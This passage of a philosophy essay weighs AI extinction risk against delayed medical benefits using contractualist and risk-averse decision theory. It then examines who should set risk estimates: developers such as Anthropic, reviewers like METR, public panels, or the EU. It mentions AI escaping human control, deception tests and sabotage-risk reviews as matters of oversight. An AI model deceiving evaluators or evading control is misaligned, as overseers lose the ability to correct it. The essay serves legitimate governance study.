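Rowe and Voorhoeve argue that caution about unknown odds is permissible and build it into an egalitarian theory, on which people's prospects and how their lives turn out both matter. If uncertainty makes a person's prospects worse, it is a burden, and it can be unfair for some people to carry more of it than others. The range of estimates for extinction is the same for everybody, but some people are more uncertain than others about whether they will benefit from AI. A rich patient can be fairly sure of getting any new treatment that exists, while a poor one may have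 no idea whether they will get it.

On their view, caution can conflict with equality when people share the same fate. Suppose we must choose between two treatments for two patients, and each patient's chance of a cure is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent with either. The first treatment will cure both patients or neither. The second will cure exactly one, though we don't know which. Egalitarians have a reason to prefer the first, because it leaves the patients equal. But a cautious person has a reason to prefer the second, because it is certain to cure one patient, while the first leaves us unsure whether we will cure two or none.

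Everyone would share the same fate in an extinction, so Rowe and Voorhoeve's view suggests an extra reason to worry about it. A contractualist would struggle to use this reason, because uncertainty about how many people will survive in total isn't any one person's complaint. Ann can object to the uncertainty in her own prospects, but the formula already covers that.

Rules like this one conflict with the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it before you know whether the event occurs. Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, raises a related objection to Rowe and Voorhoeve with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment. Jabarian argues that their theory seems to recommend the wrong action there, both morally and rationally, whether the choices come all at once or one after another.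 The cautious formula is likely to face similar problems when applied to AI, because decisions about AI also come in stages, with new evidence between them.

### Choosing for somebody else

Caution may be more appropriate when other people bear the consequences. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Lara Buchak (2017) imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. But Buchak thinks you should choose ice if you have to choose for him and don't know how he feels about risk.

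She generalises this as the Risk Principle, under which we should assume that a person is as averse to risk as anyone could reasonably be, unless we know otherwise. Her reasoning sounds very contractualist, because it holds that we are justified in choosing an option if and only if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses an example to show how much risk aversion can matter. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5 percent chance of drastic warming, which would be worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise bring them a gain of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1 percent but forgoes the gain. When outcomes are weighted only by their probability, unrestricted emissions are better, at −25 compared with −100 for limiting them. For someone who gives bad outcomes about as much extra weight as Buchak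 considers reasonable, limiting emissions is much better, at −248 compared with −764 for leaving them unrestricted.

That person cares nearly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Buchak calls her figure for the limit very speculative, but she is clear that giving all the weight to the worst outcome would be unreasonable, because it leaves no room for pursuing good ones. The gravest-estimate rule similarly gives all the weight to the highest probability. Her argument therefore gives some support to a rule that leans towards high estimates, but rather less to one that counts only the highest.

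She doesn't offer the Risk Principle as a way of choosing probabilities. The probabilities we use with it must already be reasonable. She thinks people may be able to agree on those by arguing about the evidence, but she sees little hope that they will ever share one attitude to risk.

Buchak also points out that someone who ends up badly off can fault us for taking a risk, but someone who ends up well off apparently can't fault us for missing the chance of something even better. She admits she doesn't know why, but thinks our ordinary practice supports this asymmetry. If you drive a carpool and discover that the back seat belts are broken, you need every passenger's permission to drive anyway. You don't need their permission to arrive late because you were fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to ride without them.

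This is persuasive for the carpool because nobody dies from being late. But Ben isn't asking to improve an already good life. He might die if AI is delayed, so holding back is risky for him too.

If we give losses the extra weight that Buchak considers close to the reasonable limit, a loss with probability *p* has weight 1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5. At 5 percent, Ann's complaint rises from 2 years to 4.8. If Ben's stays at 4, the break-even probability falls from 10 to 4.1 percent, so Ann now has the stronger complaint at the 5 percent estimate. But Ben's 20 percent chance of missing a cure should be weighted the same way, which raises his complaint from 4 years to 8.6. The break-even probability is then 9.2 percent, close to the original 10.

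The Risk Principle is about choices for one person, but Ann's and Ben's interests conflict. To extend it to many people, Buchak uses the veil of ignorance and assumes that the people behind it have an equal chance of being anyone. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, this approach recommends some choices that go against everyone's rational preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, finds the assumption of equal chances untenable. Buchak (2026) still argued, in a July talk, for a tight connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits and burdens among many. Even if she is right, we could use that connection to weigh Ann's prospects against Ben's only after we had settled what their prospects were.

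### Caution on both sides

The gravest-estimate rule should also apply equally to Ann and Ben. If Ann can insist on the highest reasonable value of *p*, Ben can insist on the highest reasonable value of *q*. At that value, 40 percent, his complaint weighs 8 years. The table compares this strict rule with the milder formula, using lowest estimates of 0.1 percent for *p* and 2 percent for *q*.

| Highest reasonable *p* | Ann, gravest figure | Ben, gravest figure | Ann, α = 0.6 | Ben, α = 0.6 |
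|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 8 years | 1.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 8 years | 4.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 25% | 10 years | 8 years | 6.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 90% | 36 years | 8 years | 21.6 years | 5.0 years |

If 90 percent is a reasonable estimate, Ann's complaint is far heavier than Ben's under either rule. If it isn't, and the next highest estimate is 20 percent, the two complaints weigh the same under the strict rule, and Ben's is slightly heavier under the milder one. Being cautious doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on which estimates we allow into the range. How cautious we are hardly matters, since Ann's complaint becomes the heavier once the highest estimate passes 20 percent under the strict rule or about 21 percent under the milder one.

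Even if exposing Ann to death is worse than failing to cure Ben, that isn't a reason to believe high estimates of danger more readily than high estimates of benefit.

### Which estimates are reasonable

We can at least require estimates to be coherent. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from all causes combined has made a mistake, and we can leave out their estimate. But this rules out few estimates. Buchak notes that a man can believe without contradiction that a mad scientist is probably controlling his finger. He is still unreasonable, because he fails to appreciate the force of the evidence. She concedes that it is difficult to say precisely where reasonable beliefs end.

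We could count an estimate as reasonable if enough experts hold it, which would at least stop one eccentric from deciding the matter. But any minimum, whether 5 percent of experts or 20, would be arbitrary, and the result would depend on whom we asked. A 25 percent estimate of extinction risk would probably look ordinary at the 2026 summit on existential security but extreme among superforecasters. This rule would also exclude the only expert who had seen an alarming test result, whose estimate might be the best available.

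A better test is whether the person can break an estimate into parts that other people can examine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four ways of surviving: a ban, a technical plateau, alignment and oversight. We can leave out the ban because *p* assumes that development goes ahead. If the other three are equally likely to work, an estimate of 90 percent requires each to have only a 3.5 percent chance of success, while an estimate of 0.1 percent requires each to have a 90 percent chance. Both estimates seem overconfident, especially the 90 percent one.

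But the result of that comparison depends on which possibilities we include. If we also leave out the plateau, because the builders are clearly going to succeed in making extremely powerful AI, the pessimist has to give alignment and oversight about a 5 percent chance each. The optimist has to give each about 97 percent, and now seems the more overconfident of the two. The exercise can't supply a cut-off that everyone has to accept, but it is still worthwhile because it gives critics something definite to dispute.

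We can also ask what would change a forecaster's mind. Someone who says 90 percent but would go down to 30 if a series of demanding tests found no sign of deception is responding to evidence. Someone who would explain away every possible result is not, and neither is someone at 0.1 percent who wouldn't move after the most alarming tests. This is probably the fairest of the criteria, because it doesn't depend on whether the estimate is high or low. But it assesses the forecaster more than the figure, and two people could pass it with estimates of 2 and 40 percent.

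We must apply the same test to *p* and *q*. If we reject a *p* of 90 percent because nothing comparable has ever happened, we should be equally suspicious of a *q* of 40 percent, the chance that faster AI would save Ben, since no technology has ever cured so many fatal diseases so quickly. Suppose this leaves 20 percent as the highest reasonable figure for both. Ann's complaint would then weigh 8 years and Ben's 4.

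Ann's complaint can outweigh Ben's even if an estimate of 90 percent is unreasonable. At 25 percent, her complaint is 10 years and his is 8. That estimate requires only that a plateau, alignment and oversight each have about a 37 percent chance of working, which is difficult to call unreasonable on the present evidence. But somebody more hopeful about medicine could similarly defend a *q* of 55 percent, which would raise Ben's complaint to 11 years and put it ahead of Ann's.

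## Who may settle the estimate

Ann and a developer can study the same evidence, discard every careless estimate, and still put the risk of extinction at 20 percent and 1 percent respectively. If more argument won't help, they could use the contractualist test to choose who settles the figure. They would look for the strongest complaint against letting each person or body decide, then choose the one that faces the weakest such complaint.

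People can compare how often different arrangements go wrong before they agree on *p*, so the reasoning need not be circular, even though what Ann stands to lose under any arrangement depends on *p*.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the correct risk estimate is either 1 percent, in which case development should go ahead, or 20 percent, in which case it should stop. Ann loses 8 years if the decision-maker wrongly allows development, and Ben loses 4 if they wrongly stop it. We can ignore losses from correct decisions, because someone else then had the heavier complaint.

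The error rates in this table are only illustrative. Each complaint is the error rate multiplied by the loss.

| Who decides | Allows development at 20% | Ann's complaint | Stops development at 1% | Ben's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80% of the time | 6.4 years | 5% of the time | 0.2 years |
| Public authority | 30% | 2.4 years | 20% | 0.8 years |
| Independent expert panel | 20% | 1.6 years | 15% | 0.6 years |
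| Most cautious qualified party | 1% | 0.08 years | 90% | 3.6 years |
| Vote of those affected | 35% | 2.8 years | 60% | 2.4 years |

On these rates, the panel is better for both Ann and Ben than the authority or the vote, whichever figure is right. Comparing the panel with the developer or the most cautious party requires a rough idea of which figure is right, because each complaint applies at only one of them. If we weight each complaint by the probability that its figure is right, the strongest complaint against the panel is weaker than the strongest complaint against any alternative for anyone who thinks 20 percent is between about 9 and 69 percent likely to be right. These people's average estimates of *p* range from about 2.6 to 14 percent, which includes the break-even probability, so two of them could disagree about whether to build AI and still agree to let the panel decide.

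That is the main attraction of the proposal, but people with very low estimates would still prefer the developer, and people with very high ones would prefer the veto. People could also dispute the error rates. Someone who thinks AI safety experts share a bias will expect a panel to stop development wrongly far more than 15 percent of the time.

### The complaint against each arrangement

A developer usually has the best evidence, so Ann's complaint is mainly about its conflict of interest. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than 81 billion dollars when it went public on November 19, 2026. A public statement the day before criticised the company's risk-taking, and by November 24 more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it. The newsletter's publisher organised the statement, so the newsletter isn't a neutral source. But even if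 the statement's criticism is wrong, a high official estimate of extinction risk would have been awkward for the share sale.

A developer can slant its findings without lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was over two. An outside evaluator calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public version is consistent with the private one but sounds more reassuring. Anthropic was franker with investors, warning them that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible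 Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

A public authority has less to gain from a low figure, but it may lack expert staff and may take so long that Ben dies while it deliberates. It also answers only to its own citizens. A woman in Malawi would lose as much to extinction as someone in California but can't vote in American elections. Because extinction would kill everyone, an American authority that protects its own citizens from it would protect her too. Her complaint is stronger if the authority wants a low figure because it hopes to beat a rival country to superintelligence. It is also stronger if the authority goes beyond settling *p* and counts medical benefits that Americans will get but she will never be able to afford.

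Giving a veto to the most cautious qualified party would suit Ann, and a developer would find it hard to evade because every qualified party would have to be persuaded. But Ben has the strongest complaint. If twenty qualified parties each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a project, at least one would wrongly object 64 percent of the time. With fifty parties, the figure would be 92 percent. The rule would become stricter as more parties qualified, even though AI would be no more dangerous.

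A vote on the estimate, if anyone could organise it across everyone affected, would include the woman in Malawi. But young children couldn't take part, and people's estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question. A majority vote also doesn't reduce the weight of a minority's complaint. Voting is better suited to choosing who should make the estimate, since voters can reasonably judge whom they trust.

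The main objection to an expert panel is that whoever picks its members can practically pick its estimate. A panel of superforecasters would probably report well under 1 percent, and one drawn from the 2026 summit on existential security might report 25 percent. A panel also depends on developers for evidence. After three incidents involving Anthropic's models, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, told the company that nobody outside it could evaluate its assurances "while you withhold the logs". People on both sides of the dispute would need to choose the panel's members, and the panel would need a legal right to the evidence. Without these safeguards, its error rates could be much closer to the developer's.

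### Rawls and controversial science

If a government adopts and enforces a panel's figure, people who reasonably reject the figure will have to live by it too. John Rawls's idea of public reason addresses this kind of problem by requiring political power to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry explains that the idea assumes people can disagree without being irrational, prejudiced or selfish, simply because human reasoning normally leads to different conclusions.

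In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls applies this requirement to government officials and candidates for office. It therefore covers a law that licenses or bans building AI, but not a company's private decision to build it. On matters of fact, Rawls lets people appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", a passage Badano and Bonotti quote in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*.

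Taken literally, this limit excludes every estimate of AI extinction risk. An official couldn't justify a ban by citing 20 percent, or justify a licence by citing 0.1 percent or calling the risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against restricting AI because of high estimates, but the limit applies equally to low ones.

We would then need a default. Liberals usually presume that people are free to act unless somebody can justify stopping them, which would let developers go ahead. That presumption works well for conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses it. But here neither permission nor prohibition is a neutral default between Ann and Ben, because permission has the same effect for Ann as deciding that *p* is below 10 percent, and prohibition has the same effect for Ben as deciding that it is above.

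Officials could still rely on the uncontroversial fact that experts disagree. They could say that well-qualified people put the risk on both sides of 10 percent and that nobody has a reliable way to measure it. This would justify precautions whose burdens are small enough to make them worthwhile on almost any estimate, such as testing systems and keeping the ability to halt development. But it wouldn't settle whether officials should allow a system to be built once the tests were over.

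Much also depends on what "controversial" means. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out that Rawls neither explains when science is controversial nor justifies keeping controversial science out of politics. *Public reason, civic trust and conclusions of science* holds that the purpose of public reason is trust between citizens. That might suggest excluding whatever many citizens reject, but then anyone with a large audience could make a well-supported finding inadmissible. Weithman, in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, describes how the broadcaster Laura Ingraham dismissed a lack of supportive clinical trials by joking that scientists would want a controlled study of whether the sky is blue. A more sensible rule would count a finding as controversial only if people who accept scientific methods disagree about it. This rule would admit clinical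 trials but still exclude estimates of extinction risk, because careful researchers disagree about them.

Badano and Bonotti defend a less restrictive standard, accessibility. A reason is accessible if it is justified by standards everybody shares, even if some people reject the conclusion. Philosophers distinguish this from the stricter standard of shareability, which requires that everybody could accept the reason as their own, and from the weaker standard of intelligibility, which requires only that the reason make sense by the standards of the person who offers it. Badano and Bonotti reject shareability as too restrictive and intelligibility as too permissive, and they use scientific reasons to show that accessibility is not too restrictive.

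Under the accessibility standard, an official could use part of an extinction estimate in a public justification. The two researchers who started at 2 and 0.2 percent agreed on how strongly a deception test pointed towards catastrophe. Other people can check that judgement by repeating the test, so the official could rely on it. The starting figures are much harder to defend by shared standards. The official could tell the public that the test had raised the estimated risk several times over, but not whether the risk was now 15 or 1.7 percent. After a second alarming test, both researchers would be above 10 percent, and the official could justify stopping without choosing between them. But somebody who had started at one in a million would still be far below 10 percent, so the official would also need public grounds for ruling out such a low starting figure.

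### Who assesses the risk in 2026

The nearest thing to an international panel is the group behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and others. More than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated an adviser, but most countries had no nominee of their own. The report describes experts as widely divided on how likely AI is to escape human control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page. So the panel that comes closest to being independent reports the disagreement without settling it. In July,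 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which suggests that experts don't consider the methods ready.

Companies assess their own systems. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create the same danger, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. This safeguard is sensible because a contractualist testing a principle for all developers can't accept that argument from each of them.

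Anthropic must get an outside review only if its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and it has removed important information from the public report. The company itself decides whether both conditions are met, though the trust can also request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must not have a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic grades risk in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use terms such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely" for the steps of the argument. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is hardly an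 independent check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have likewise organised their safety frameworks around thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than around a probability of extinction.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments without simply endorsing them. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That review came out almost four months after the date it assessed.

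METR's independence is open to question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. An October 2026 article by the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can no longer veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to contradict the company is some evidence against capture, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR can't stop a project it disagrees with, only publish its disagreement.

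The European Union gives outsiders a firmer legal role. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among these risks. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm and to report to the EU's AI Office, but they may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely".

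None of these bodies has given an official probability that AI will kill everyone. CBS News reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it at over 10 percent, but that is his personal estimate. It needn't conflict with his employer's grade of "low", which covers particular models, because his estimate is about AI that doesn't exist yet.

For the same reason, a contractualist can't use a run of low grades as an estimate of *p*. If "low" meant 0.5 percent, and a company published a report with that grade every four months for ten years, the total risk would be about 14 percent, above Ann and Ben's break-even probability. In an earlier review of one model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) was also more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but nobody could safely gather it for a model that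 might kill everyone.

Developers still settle the estimate in practice, although Anthropic, one of the largest, doesn't consider this ideal. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. But it won't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others don't, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

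### A fair decision and a heavy complaint

Even an ideal panel could be wrong. Suppose it settles on 2 percent after hearing everyone fairly, and development goes ahead, but the evidence supports 20 percent. Ann's complaint still weighs 8 years, because the ruling hasn't made her any safer. Similarly, an innocent person imprisoned after a fair trial loses as many years as one imprisoned after a rigged trial. The objection is that a fair procedure can make a decision legitimate, meaning others ought to respect it, without making anyone's complaint lighter.

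A contractualist could accept this and keep the two matters separate. The panel's ruling might mean that Ann shouldn't sabotage the developer's computers, and that the developer isn't to blame for trusting the ruling. Ann could still be right that her complaint was heavier than Ben's and that the panel should have ruled the other way. Most people probably think this way about elections they lose. But then the procedure has settled only how people should behave towards one another, not whether anyone could reasonably reject building AI.

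A more ambitious reply is to include the procedure in the principle under test. Ann would then have to object to a principle such as "developers may build AI only if an independent panel puts *p* below 10 percent". If 20 percent is the right figure, her complaint against that principle is 1.6 years at the rates in the table, compared with 6.4 years if developers decide for themselves. On this view, the procedure does lighten her complaint, because it makes her less likely to face a danger she shouldn't have to face. She can't reasonably reject the principle if every alternative would give somebody a heavier complaint.

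This reply works before the panel rules, but it is weaker afterwards. Under Frick's Decomposition Test, a fair ruling can't justify every later step, just as a fair draw couldn't justify ordering the loaded planes to take off. If strong new evidence of danger appears after the ruling, the developer can't justify the next step to Ann by saying the panel was fair. The principle would have to require the panel to reconsider and the developer to wait while it did.

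A fair hearing can also answer a separate complaint, that other people are gambling with Ann's life without giving her any say. The woman in Malawi has this complaint whether *p* is 1 percent or 20 percent. A panel that represented her would largely remove it, but her complaint about the danger itself would weigh as much as before.

Elections and courts are easier to accept because people can usually correct a wrong result at the next election or on appeal. Nobody could correct a mistake after extinction, so a wrong decision to go ahead is much harder to defend on these grounds than a wrong decision to wait. Ben can fairly reply that waiting isn't reversible for him either, since he may die before the panel looks at the figure again.
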